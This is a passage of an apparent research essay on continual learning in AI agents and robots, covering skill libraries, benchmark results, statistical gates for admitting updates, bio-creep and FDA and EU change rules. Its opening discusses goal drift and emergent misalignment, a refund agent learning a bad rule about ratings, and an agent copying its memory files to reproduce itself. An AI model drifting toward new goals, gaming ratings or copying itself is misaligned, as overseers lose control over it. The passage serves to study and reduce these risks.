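There is little direct evidence for any of this. In emergent misalignment, narrow training can change a model's behavior in many areas at once, but Betley and colleagues describe the result as diffuse and not directed at a goal. The refund agent learned a bad rule about ratings, which is much less than a new long-term aim. Liu and colleagues found no clear loss of safety in agents that modified themselves while using Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The argument is strongest for future systems that learn continuously for months, which these experiments did not test.

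The essay also discusses ways to reduce the risk, such as bounded updates, which keep a system from drifting too far from the version that developers tested. Limits on average behavior can still miss a rare but important change, as in the KL calculation, but they would make a complete change of goals less likely. However, companies may feel commercial pressure to release agents with unlimited learning if these turn out to be much more capable.

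Another approach is to keep what the agent learns in readable text, so that people or other models can look for worrying changes and remove them. This would probably catch an explicit decision to pursue a new goal. It would be less effective against the kind of drift Zhao and colleagues found, because a reviewer could read all of those memories and find nothing objectionable. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent trying to reproduce itself could take its files and would not need to steal any weights.

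For systems whose weights change, developers could repeat character training, which teaches a model the values and personality it should have. The essay suggests a cycle like Cursor's, with a small amount of this training before each daily release. Fast updates would then improve safety by letting developers correct a newly discovered fault within a day. But Shao and colleagues' short round of safety training raised the share of safe responses by only about three percentage points, and the models in *An Emergent Mirage* could become misaligned again after each correction. Developers would have to repeat the training for as long as the system keeps learning, and measure each time whether it had worked.

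## What a fixed library costs in capability

A developer can prevent many of these changes by freezing both the weights and the library, but this also prevents the system from getting better at its job. The hospital robot may have no skill for a door, as happened with the C-shaped bars. It may have a skill that opens the door less reliably than a skill designed for that door would. A skill that worked well last year may also fail more often now because the hospital has fitted stiffer door closers.

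### Coverage loss and selection loss

Let *B*(*x*) be the highest success rate that any behavior could achieve in situation *x* with the same hardware. If *V*ᵢ(*x*) is the success rate of skill *i* and the selector chooses skill *s*, the robot falls short of the best achievable performance by

*B*(*x*) − *V*ₛ(*x*) = [*B*(*x*) − max *V*ᵢ(*x*)] + [max *V*ᵢ(*x*) − *V*ₛ(*x*)]

where the maximum is over all the skills in the library. The first bracket is the coverage loss, which the robot would suffer even with a perfect selector. It is largest when no skill works at all, and it grows when a skill goes out of date. The second bracket is the selection loss, which comes from choosing a worse skill than the best one available. Cully's damaged arm suffered a coverage loss when its map contained no posture that still worked, while the agents that overlooked the right skills among 34,000 suffered a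 selection loss.

Adding a skill can't increase the coverage loss, because the best of 51 skills is at least as good as the best of 50. But it adds another skill that the selector can choose by mistake. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 60% of a hospital's doors have levers, 30% have straight push bars and 10% have C-shaped bars, and that the best possible skill for each would work 95% of the time. The robot has a lever skill and a straight-bar skill, each of which works 90% of the time on its own kind of door and never on the others. The manufacturer adds an equally good skill for C-shaped bars, but the selector sometimes confuses the two kinds of bar.

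| Library | Coverage loss | Selection loss | Doors opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two skills | 14 points | 0 | 81.0% |
| Three skills, selector confuses 10% of bars | 5 points | 3.6 points | 86.4% |
| Three skills, selector confuses 30% of bars | 5 points | 10.8 points | 79.2% |

The new skill helps only if the selector picks the wrong skill for fewer than 25% of the bars. Above that, the robot loses more on straight bars, which are three times as common, than it gains on C-shaped ones. If the robot could notice a failure and try the other skill, most wrong selections would only delay it.

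Language-model agents can also do well with fewer skills. In *SkillEvoReg* (2026), agents learned skills from 50 tasks, then used the frozen library on 50 new ones. A method that limited the growth of the library did about as well as the usual approach, or better, in all five subject areas. The method also shortened and simplified the skills, so the result can't be attributed to the smaller number of skills alone.

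### What human-written skills add

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured how much a good library helps a general model. The current version of their benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most would take a human specialist between one and four hours, and a program checks every result. The researchers compared three conditions:

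- The agent receives only the task.
- The agent can also open skills that people wrote for this type of problem.
- The agent first writes its own skills, then solves the task with only those.

They ran all three conditions with three agents:

| Agent | No skills | Human-written skills | Change with human-written skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
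| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

In an earlier version of the benchmark, self-written skills lowered the pass rate by only about 1.3 points on average. The larger losses in the table come from the current version. Li and colleagues give three reasons for them: some agents never opened the skills they had written, writing them took effort away from the task, and some skills were wrong but written with confidence.

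Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains of 4.1 to 25.7 points depending on the combination. By field, the gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6), where models' weights already encode more of the standard procedures. On one task, which involved replaying a log of a language model's cached text, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%.

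These averages probably overstate what a typical skill adds. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and every remaining task came with relevant skills, whereas a company's library would have gaps. The agents could also work without a skill, so the results apply to an advisory library. With a closed library, agents would fail every task that no skill covers, whereas these agents solved about a third of the tasks unaided.

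Even relevant skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some prescribed an overly complicated procedure, and others replaced a better method the model would have chosen itself. Tasks with one to three skills improved by 18 to 19 points, compared with 10.1 points for tasks with four or more. This fits the idea that extra skills make selection harder, though tasks that need many skills may also be harder in other ways. Skills of standard length added 21.5 points, but the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7.

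### Skills that improve through practice

Agents do poorly with skills they write without testing, but people no longer have to write the skills for them. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that automatically optimized skills outperformed human-written ones across 83 SkillsBench tasks. The agents, all using GPT-6 Luna, passed 60.7% of attempts with optimized skills, 56.4% with human-written skills, 45.5% without skills and 42.9% with skills they wrote without testing.

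The optimizing agent uses the same model as the agent that solves the tasks, so the improvement doesn't come from a stronger teacher. It works in a loop:

1. It runs the current skill on practice tasks and looks for the cause of each failure.
2. It writes one or two revised versions and tests them.
3. A separate reviewer rejects versions that are unusable, change nothing important, or never get opened.
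4. The optimizer picks the version to develop further, or stops. It may try up to four versions per skill.

The instructions for this procedure are themselves a skill, which the agent had improved in the same way. With the original instructions, the pass rate was 55.9%, so improving them added almost five points.

The overall lead over human-written skills depends heavily on a few tasks:

| Field | Tasks | No skills | Human-written | Optimized |
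|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| Software engineering | 14 | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Natural science | 14 | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance | 9 | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |

Without the five mathematics tasks, the lead shrinks from 4.3 points to about 1.3. In science, finance and cybersecurity, human experts evidently put knowledge into their skills that the agent did not discover through practice. But optimized skills reached a 30.5% pass rate on 19 tasks that agents had failed both with human-written skills and with no skills. A library with both kinds of skills could therefore cover more tasks than a library with only one.

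The optimizer made a separate skill for every task, which may be impractical for a company with thousands of different jobs. Each skill used an average of 8.7 million input tokens. The method also needs a program to score the results, which is easy to write for a spreadsheet but hard for a negotiation. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) found that outside feedback steadily improved skills over several rounds, while agents that judged their own work drifted without making progress. It also found that skills could make agents worse at open-ended tasks by restricting them too much.

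### Instructions or tested solvers

In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) separately measured the effects of a skill's written advice and its programs on 12 types of investment task, such as choosing a portfolio or estimating losses in a market crash. They gave agents the advice, the programs, or the complete package, and averaged the results of eight models. Perfect answers would score 100.

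| What the agent received | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 36.6 | |
| Skills it wrote during the task | 37.1 | +0.5 |
| Human-written documents only | 42.2 | +5.6 |
| Programs only | 56.1 | +19.5 |
| Documents and programs | 52.8 | +16.2 |

Most of the gain came from the programs. A language model may choose the right formula but make mistakes copying the data into it. One of these tasks requires a table of 900 numbers, and small copying errors change which portfolio comes out as best. A validated program reads the original table directly.

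The documents sometimes hurt performance. In the market-crash tasks, agents scored 46.9 with programs alone but 28.1 with the complete package. They had only 12 turns per task and used some of them to find and read the documents. The agents also called the programs differently in the two conditions, which may explain part of the gap.

Documents helped most when agents had to identify a portfolio's main risks. The average score was 38.2 with documents and 2.9 with programs. But the grader accepted only four exact labels, and the document listed them, so much of this gain came from learning those labels. When Bek and colleagues corrected this and two other scoring problems, the complete package's advantage across the six models that ran reliably fell from 37.6 to 7.9 points on the risk task, but only from 21.8 to 19.2 points overall.

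### Borrowed skills and tailored ones

A library often contains something close to the right skill. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much performance is lost by using a skill that is only close. Its method improves one skill file while the model's weights stay frozen. A second model reads records of successes and failures and proposes small edits, and the software keeps an edited version only if it scores higher on separate tasks. On six benchmarks, this raised GPT-5.5's average score from 58.8% to 82.3%.

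Few edits pass this test. *SkillOpt*, Microsoft's own summary of the work, reports that the final files contain one to four accepted edits and have a median length of about 920 tokens. A single edit produced a 39-point gain on questions about office documents.

The researchers then moved finished skills to a different agent program or a smaller model, and compared them with skills optimized for the new setting:

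| Skill made for | Used with | Tasks | No skill | Borrowed skill | Tailored skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Codex | Mathematics | 35.2% | 48.0% | 78.4% |
| Codex | Claude Code | Mathematics | 40.8% | 42.4% | 56.5% |
| Claude Code | Codex | Spreadsheets | 27.5% | 71.1% | 85.0% |
| Codex | Claude Code | Spreadsheets | 22.1% | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | Spreadsheets | 23.5% | 26.5% | 42.5% |

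Every borrowed skill was better than none, but the benefit compared with a tailored skill varied widely. In the first row, the borrowed skill provided only 30% of the gain that a tailored one did, although both agents used GPT-5.5. In the fourth row, the borrowed skill did slightly better than the tailored one. A developer therefore can't estimate this part of the coverage loss from how similar two settings look, and has to test the skill in the new setting.

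A badly matched skill can also be worse than no skill. On simulated household tasks, a human-written skill lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 73.1% to 56.7%, while an optimized skill raised it to 85.8%.

### Changing text or changing weights

Yang and colleagues compared SkillOpt only with other methods that change text, so their results don't show whether training the weights would have worked better. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares changing text with training weights on six kinds of task, using the same base model, Qwen3 8B, for both.

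GEPA improves prompts by trial and error. A language model reads a record of attempts at a few examples, including any error messages, and suggests a revised prompt. GEPA keeps the revised prompt if it does better on those examples. It also keeps prompts that are best on at least one example, even if their average score is lower, so that one early success doesn't end the search.

For the weights, the researchers used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same problem several times, and every attempt gets an advantage:

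*A* = (its reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a small constant)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

| Task | Original model | Trained weights (GRPO) | Improved prompts (GEPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that require several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Fact-checking | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
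| Delegating work without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA outperformed GRPO on five of the six tasks, using an average of 3,936 attempts per task compared with GRPO's 24,000. A frozen model can therefore gain a lot from better prompts, and a developer on a small budget may do better by changing prompts than by training. The comparison doesn't show whether prompts would still do better after much longer training.

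*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares an author with GEPA, found a larger role for the weights. The researchers alternated between improving prompts with GEPA and training the weights, then tested the results separately and together. On a difficult fact-checking benchmark, the model got 21.2% right with both the new weights and the new prompts, 11.6% with only the new weights, and 10.6% with only the new prompts. On mathematics, the weights provided almost the whole gain, from 20.0% to 47.2%. That experiment started from a model that was relatively poor at following instructions, which may have made prompts look less useful than they would be elsewhere.

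Changing a model's text has an advantage over changing its weights when the model fails at almost everything. If every attempt in a group earns a reward of 0, no attempt scores above or below the group's average, so the weights don't move. An error message can still show what went wrong. Tiwari and colleagues demonstrated this with a puzzle about finding a path between two points in a network. When they only trained the weights, the model made almost no progress for about 250 steps. When they also improved the prompt, it began to succeed after about 50.

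The combined method also changed the model less than training alone did. At the same score, its KL divergence from the original model was up to 70% lower. By Pinsker's inequality, a 70% reduction would lower the upper bound on the increase in any failure rate by about 45%, and the developer would get better performance as well.

A model with frozen weights can avoid some of the capability loss from a fixed library if the library's text can still be updated. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOS*, paired a frozen Qwen3-8B with a second model that they had trained to add, revise and delete skills after each task. On simulated household tasks, the success rate rose from 47.9% without a library to 61.2%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro managed the library without such training, the success rate was only 50.7%, so knowing what to store seems to be a separate ability.

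An organized library may not be necessary. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 related tasks in each of five fields, with feedback after every task. Working through the tasks in sequence improved results in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. In a comparison using two models in law, finance and healthcare, agents averaged 46.5% when they started afresh on each task, 56.9% when they kept their earlier work and feedback in the context window, and 56.8% when they also maintained skills. Skills helped with repeated procedures and strict formats, but keeping only the earlier work and feedback was often better for open-ended questions. The benchmark did not test changes to the weights.

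What a model learns through changes to its weights may carry over to new tasks more easily than what it learns through prompts. In *RLHarness* (2026), weights trained on one visual reasoning task improved performance on every other task tested, though only modestly. Continuing training with a prompt from a related task gave worse results than using the matching prompt in all four cases.

### Robots that train on their own work

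A robot can follow a written instruction to check the filter before making coffee, but written instructions are a poor way to teach it how hard to press. Robots therefore have more to gain from new weights, which helped the Carnegie Mellon door robot.

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence described a larger version of this idea in *π∗0.6*. Its robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes, and a person sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second neural network learned to estimate how far a robot was from finishing. If an action brought the robot closer to finishing than expected, the software labeled it good. The company then retrained the main model on the labeled experience, and in use the software prompted it to produce good actions.

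On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate. Fewer failures can explain only part of the gain in throughput. If the failure rate fell from 20% to 10%, a robot working at the same speed would complete one-eighth more tasks. To double its throughput, it would also have to work about 1.8 times as fast. A better selector couldn't make the robot that much faster unless the library already contained faster movements.

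Physical Intelligence collected experience and retrained its model in rounds, so these gains don't require weights that change continuously. A developer could freeze the model after each round and test, for example, whether a faster robot still stops when it touches a person.

### Skills that go out of date

A skill can become worse without any change to its files, for example when a website moves a button, a supplier changes its invoice format, or doctors revise a guideline. Utah's acne pilot could not add even a clearly better cream without a signed amendment.

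If each of 50 skills has a 2% chance of going out of date in any month, each has a 78% chance (0.98¹²) of still being current after a year, and about 11 of the 50 will need repairs. At the same rate, a library of 5,000 skills would need about 1,100 repairs. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), a survey, concludes that maintaining skills by hand becomes increasingly impractical as their number grows, and that large libraries are likely to accumulate conflicting content.

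A skill that works as well as before can also fall behind as the best achievable performance improves. On SkillsBench, using the same agent software, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate was 3.6 points higher than Opus 4.7's without skills, but only 1.0 point higher with them. The benefit of the skills fell from 11.1 to 8.4 points. Differences this small could be due to chance, but one would expect this pattern if the newer model already knew some of what the skills explain. As models improve, a mandatory skill may increasingly prevent them from using a better method.

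Adapting the weights doesn't guarantee that a system stays current either. Neural networks can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, as they specialize. Tiwari and colleagues trained one model on mathematics by reinforcement learning alone and then tried to teach it fact-checking. Its accuracy on the new task dropped to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run. A model trained on mathematics with their combined method still learned fact-checking about as well as the original model. In another experiment, where the task changed every 200 steps, ordinary training improved accuracy on the second task by 2.6 points, compared with 21.3 points for the combined method.

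### When a known defect has to wait

Standing still can also be dangerous. If a manufacturer discovers a defect but can't change the robots until the next approved release, the expected number of accidents in the meantime is

accidents = probability of an accident per use × uses per day × days of waiting

Suppose a hospital group's 30 robots use the push-bar skill 600 times a day in total, and the door hits someone's foot once in every 6,000 uses. That is one injury every ten days. If the next release is 90 days away, the group should expect nine more injuries from a known defect.

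Testing accounts for only a small part of this delay. To show with 95% confidence that a repaired skill causes such an accident less than once in 6,000 uses, the manufacturer needs 17,973 trials without an accident. At one minute per trial, a single test robot would need 12.5 days, during which the old skill would cause an average of 1.25 injuries. Ten test robots would need about 30 hours. Most of the nine injuries would therefore result from the release schedule, and the manufacturer could prevent them without reducing the testing.

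The hospital could also switch off the push-bar skill immediately. The robots would then call a porter up to 600 times a day. The delays might be acceptable for linen, but late medicine can harm a patient, so the safety case should include harm caused by robots stopping as well as moving.

A robot that adapts in the field could start to correct such a defect the same day, but only if its rewards reflect the injury. If the robot earns a reward whenever it gets through a door, an attempt that hits someone's foot still counts as a success, and more practice could make the accident more common.

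## Letting libraries and weights change only through tests

A manufacturer can let its robots improve without letting them change freely. If the hospital needs a skill for C-shaped bars, the manufacturer can develop it away from the working robots and release it only once it passes an admission gate. The manufacturer can put new weights through a gate too. The protection depends on what the gate measures and how often the developer reuses the same test cases.

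### From proposal to rollback

A gated change goes through five steps:

1. **Propose.** An engineer or a learning agent prepares a new version but does not put it into service.
2. **Test.** Software compares it with the current version, using criteria that the developer fixed beforehand.
3. **Admit or reject.** If the new version misses any criterion, the current one stays in use.
4. **Monitor.** The developer watches for failures that the tests missed.
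5. **Roll back.** If such failures appear, the developer restores the earlier version.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends a similar cycle. The developer updates the model offline, tests it on new and old tasks together, checks that it respects the safety constraints, and only then deploys it.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a compact notation for this. A system has weights θ and a stored state *s*, which includes its memories and skills. Learning from experience *e* produces a new pair, U(θ, *s*, *e*). A gated system adopts the new pair only if the pair passes the tests, and otherwise keeps (θ, *s*).

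The work at each step depends on what is changing. In this table, an adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer attaches to a frozen model.

| Step | Text skill | Program | Adapter | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Edit a file | Edit code | Train the extra weights | Retrain all the weights |
| Test | Run the agent with and without the skill, using the model that will read it | Run software tests, then the same comparison | Test the model with the adapter attached, including on unrelated behavior | Test every important behavior again |
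| Admit | A reviewer can read it, but the model interprets it | A reviewer can read it, and software can restrict its permissions | Reading the weights reveals little, so the decision rests on tests | As for an adapter, but with far more weights |
| Monitor | Record when the agent opens the skill and what happens next | Record calls, settings and errors | Record which adapter is active | Track the behavior of the whole system |
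| Roll back | Restore the old file | Restore the old code | Detach the adapter | Restore the old copy of the network |

Rollback can be incomplete in every column because it does not remove memories or skills that the agent derived from the faulty version. The developer therefore needs a record of what the agent created while the faulty version was active.

### SkillGen counts repairs and regressions

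Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLGEN*, describe a gate for text skills. Their system studies an agent's successes and failures, writes a skill, and runs the agent on a separate set of verification tasks with and without it. A repair is a task that the agent completes only with the skill. A regression is a task that it completes only without the skill. The net gain is

*G* = repairs − regressions

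and the skill becomes active only if *G* is at least 2 and at least 5% of the number of verification tasks. With 100 tasks, for example, 12 repairs and six regressions give a net gain of 6, which passes. The system writes up to eight versions, keeps the one with the highest net gain, and then applies this rule. The agent never loads a skill that fails.

The researchers tested the results on new tasks, in 80 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy rose in 50, stayed the same in 25 and fell in five. The gate blocked some bad skills, including one that would have lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on programming problems from 25.3% to 16.0%.

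Verification also accepted some harmful skills. One skill for household tasks fixed 51 of Llama-3.1-8B's failures but turned 57 of its successes into failures. In a separate chemistry test, an accepted skill reduced Mistral-Nemo's accuracy from 43.3% to 20.0%. The researchers had only 30 chemistry questions for building the skill and set aside nine of them for verification, so a net gain of two questions was enough to activate it.

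When Ma, Huang and colleagues gave finished skills to other models, about 30% of the 120 transfers lowered performance. A company that replaces its model should therefore test its skills again. Building and testing a skill cost about $8 on average in their study, so retesting is affordable.

### Skill-V lets experience refute a contract

SkillGen makes one decision about a finished skill, while *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps revising skills as evidence comes in. Each skill has a purpose, a procedure, a version number and, once the system has written one, a rubric. The rubric is a list of conditions that software can check against the agent's actions and observations, such as "the agent has put down two different objects".

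The rubric predicts whether an attempt succeeded, so experience can prove it wrong. If an attempt satisfies the rubric but the task fails, the rubric may be too lenient. If the task succeeds but the attempt violates the rubric, it may be too strict. A language model then proposes a revision, and software applies the old and new rubrics to a stored set of earlier attempts. The system accepts the revision only if all three of these conditions hold:

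- The disagreement rate, which is the share of attempts where rubric and outcome differ, does not rise.
- The false-negative rate, which is the share of successful attempts that the rubric rejects, does not rise.
- Balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of successes and failures that the rubric classifies correctly, does not fall.

A revision that changes a mandatory condition must also improve at least one of these measures. No revision may alter the skill's protected purpose.

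In one case, a rubric accepted an attempt in which the agent had collected only one of two required objects, so the system added a counter for distinct objects. In another, a rubric rejected a successful attempt because it treated two identical actions in a row as a loop, so the system raised the threshold to three. The revised rubric still rejected two-thirds of the successful attempts in the stored set, but it passed the gate, which only requires a revision to do better than its predecessor.

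Ma, Qian and colleagues compared several versions of the system on simulated household tasks:

| How the library could change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No changes | 73.4% |
| New skills, no revisions | 68.8% |
| New skills, revisions based only on failures | 67.2% |
| New skills and all revisions, without the evidence gate | 75.0% |
| New skills and all revisions, with the evidence gate | 95.3% |

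Without the gate, the system made 46 revisions, nine of which worsened at least one of the three measures. With the gate, it made ten revisions, none of which worsened any measure.

The 20-point difference is surprisingly large, because removing the finished agent's entire library lowered its performance by only 16.7 points. Either the ungated library was worse than having no skills, or it also harmed the agent's weights, which were training at the same time and which Skill-V does not gate.

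New skills don't have to pass a gate either. The agent can use a skill as soon as the system writes it, even before the skill has a rubric. The evidence gate checks whether a rubric describes past attempts correctly, whereas SkillGen tests whether the agent does better with the skill. A developer who needs assurance that a skill helps before the agent uses it would have to add a test like SkillGen's. Ma, Qian and colleagues also note that the system never deletes a bad skill, and that old attempts may be misleading if the environment changes.

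### How bad changes pass by luck

Suppose a skill repairs 10% of tasks and breaks another 10%, so that it has no benefit overall. In a small test it may still repair more than it breaks. These are its chances of passing SkillGen's rule, with the last column assuming eight independent attempts at writing such a skill:

| Verification tasks | Net gain required | One version passes | At least one of eight passes |
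|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 30% | 94% |
| 100 | 5 | 16% | 74% |
| 400 | 20 | 1.5% | 11% |

Each of SkillGen's eight versions builds on feedback about the previous one, so the versions are not independent. This probably makes their scores more alike, but it also lets the system tailor the skill to the verification tasks, so the best version's score on those tasks tends to be too high. In Ma, Huang and colleagues' experiments, the best version gained 8.1 points on the tasks used to select it. On new tasks, the average gain across eight models was about 5.3 points, although the two figures may cover somewhat different runs.

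According to *SAGE* (2026), gates that use only an average score favor edits that score well by luck, and can hide regressions behind a larger number of repairs. SAGE's gate compares results task by task, penalizes regressions more heavily, and admits an edit only if its repairs are statistically significant. For the skill with 12 repairs and six regressions, there would be a 12% chance of at least 12 repairs out of 18 if each changed result were equally likely to be a repair or a regression. A standard 5% test would reject the skill, whereas 13 repairs and five regressions would just pass.

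Using new test cases every time doesn't solve the problem by itself. In one experiment in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), 39% of the changes accepted with new cases were harmful, compared with 25% when the system reused its cases. The difference was not statistically significant, but new cases did not remove the noise from each comparison. A more careful statistical gate did better in some runs, but an early version accepted three harmful changes out of eight. Its estimate of how much candidates varied had fallen to zero, and it began to accept changes that had scored worse. So developers need to test the gate as well.

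Another approach is to limit what the system learns from each test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) reveals only whether a change passed, and divides the permitted risk of error among all the possible sequences of earlier decisions. With ten rounds, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such sequences. Suppose a manufacturer wants at most a 5% chance of ever admitting a version that fails more than once in 1,000 uses. In a simple form of this method, each version must pass about 9,920 cases without a failure, and the manufacturer can use the same cases in all ten rounds. Using a new set each round would take about 5,300 cases per round, or 53,000 in total. Reuse therefore requires fewer test cases but more test runs, because each version must run on 9,920 cases instead of 5,300.

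Gates can also let performance slip gradually. If each new version may be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can reduce a 90% success rate to 80% without breaking the rule. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated several policies and found that bio-creep occurred regularly unless the policy controlled the error rate over the whole series of updates. The policies that did so limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful changes.

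*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) measures the largest fall from any earlier version to a later one, which would reveal such a decline. Its gate also allows a small loss per change but limits the risk of larger ones. Such guarantees depend on assumptions. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods of preventing bio-creep work only if the data keep coming from the same distribution, and hospitals' patients and practices change.

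### Libraries of adapters

A developer can also build a library of weights. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. One layer of a large model might multiply its input by a table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* frozen and trains two narrow tables, *B* and *A*, so that the layer uses

*W* + *BA*

If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as *W*. The hospital robot could have one adapter for stiff doors and another for wet floors, and its selector would attach the right one. No weights change during deployment, so this is a closed library of tested networks.

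Since new weights can affect unrelated behavior, the manufacturer should also check whether the robot still stops for people while the stiff-door adapter is active. With 50 adapters used one at a time, the manufacturer has 51 networks to test, including the original. Letting the robot also attach two at once adds another 1,225.

*Palette* (2026) tries to make such combinations predictable. Its adapters let authorized users relax a language model's refusals in particular subject areas. During training, each adapter learns to leave the model's internal activity nearly unchanged outside its own area, and the developer can then combine adapters by adding their weights. For an input *x*, one layer with two adapters calculates

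(*W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂)*x* = *Wx* + *B*₁*A*₁*x* + *B*₂*A*₂*x*

If *x* belongs only to the first area, the last term should be close to zero, so the result is nearly what the first adapter would produce alone. The argument is weaker for a request that belongs to both areas. Each adapter then changes the input to later layers, where the other adapter also acts. Testing the adapters separately doesn't cover this interaction.

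Combined adapters can perform poorly because the individual adapters were already weak. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) notes that researchers often use public adapters without checking how well each one works alone. When its researchers used only adapters that had passed such a check, two standard merging methods preserved nearly as much performance on the protected tasks as expected from the individual adapters. This is encouraging for libraries that test adapters before admitting them, but the study measured task performance and does not establish that a rare dangerous failure stays rare after merging.

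### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices obtain approval for certain changes in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can later update its AI software without a new application for each update. The agency finalized its advice in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued it in August 2025, which is the current version. A plan has three parts:

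- A description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- A modification protocol sets out the data, training methods, tests, pass criteria and update procedure for each change.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

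The guidance doesn't specify the numbers, so suppose the original sensitivity is 95% and the margin is two percentage points. If the new version detects 190 of 200 emergencies, its measured sensitivity is also 95%. But the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 92%, below the 93% limit, so the update fails. If the new version detects 950 of 1,000, the interval extends down only to 93.6%, and the update passes.

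In the same example, it turns out that a retrained model can predict instability before it begins. Even though this ability is useful, the manufacturer can't advertise it without a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing it.

The FDA recommends testing each version against both the original device and the most recent version, which makes bio-creep easier to detect. It also asks manufacturers how they will keep repeated use of the same test data from biasing the results, and whether they have criteria for rolling back an update. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the cause, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the device unchanged.

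The guidance isn't binding, but an authorized plan has legal force. A device may count as adulterated or misbranded if its maker departs from the plan (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). In another of the guidance's examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software for particular hospitals, as its plan allows, but has to use a different standard for judging the right answers than the one in the plan. The manufacturer must therefore submit a new application.

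This example also shows that a plan can cover different versions for different sites. FDA will even consider automatic updates, including continuous ones, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on how much these may change the system. A plan works best when the developer can predict what the system will need to learn, so it would suit the known problem of stiff doors better than whatever a robot might discover in its first year at a new hospital.

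### European rules for AI and aviation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Providers must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it, and must repeat this assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

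These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law.

European aviation guidance is more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, and leaves out systems that learn in operation. A manufacturer could still collect data from flights, retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the new version.

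### When every user has a different version

Test gates are hardest to apply when each copy of a system learns separately. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) mainly objects that many rules treat a model as a finished product, whereas learning from each user could produce at least as many models as there are users.

If each of the hospital group's 30 robots produced new weights every day, the manufacturer would have to test 10,950 versions a year. At 2,995 one-minute trials per version, testing for just one kind of failure would keep about 62 test robots busy around the clock. If the robots pooled their experience and received one new version a week, a single test robot could do the work in less than a third of the year. But pooling gives up some of the benefit of learning on site, since a habit that works in one ward may be useless in another. Software can be tested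 much faster, and Cursor's five-hour cycle includes a check for regressions.

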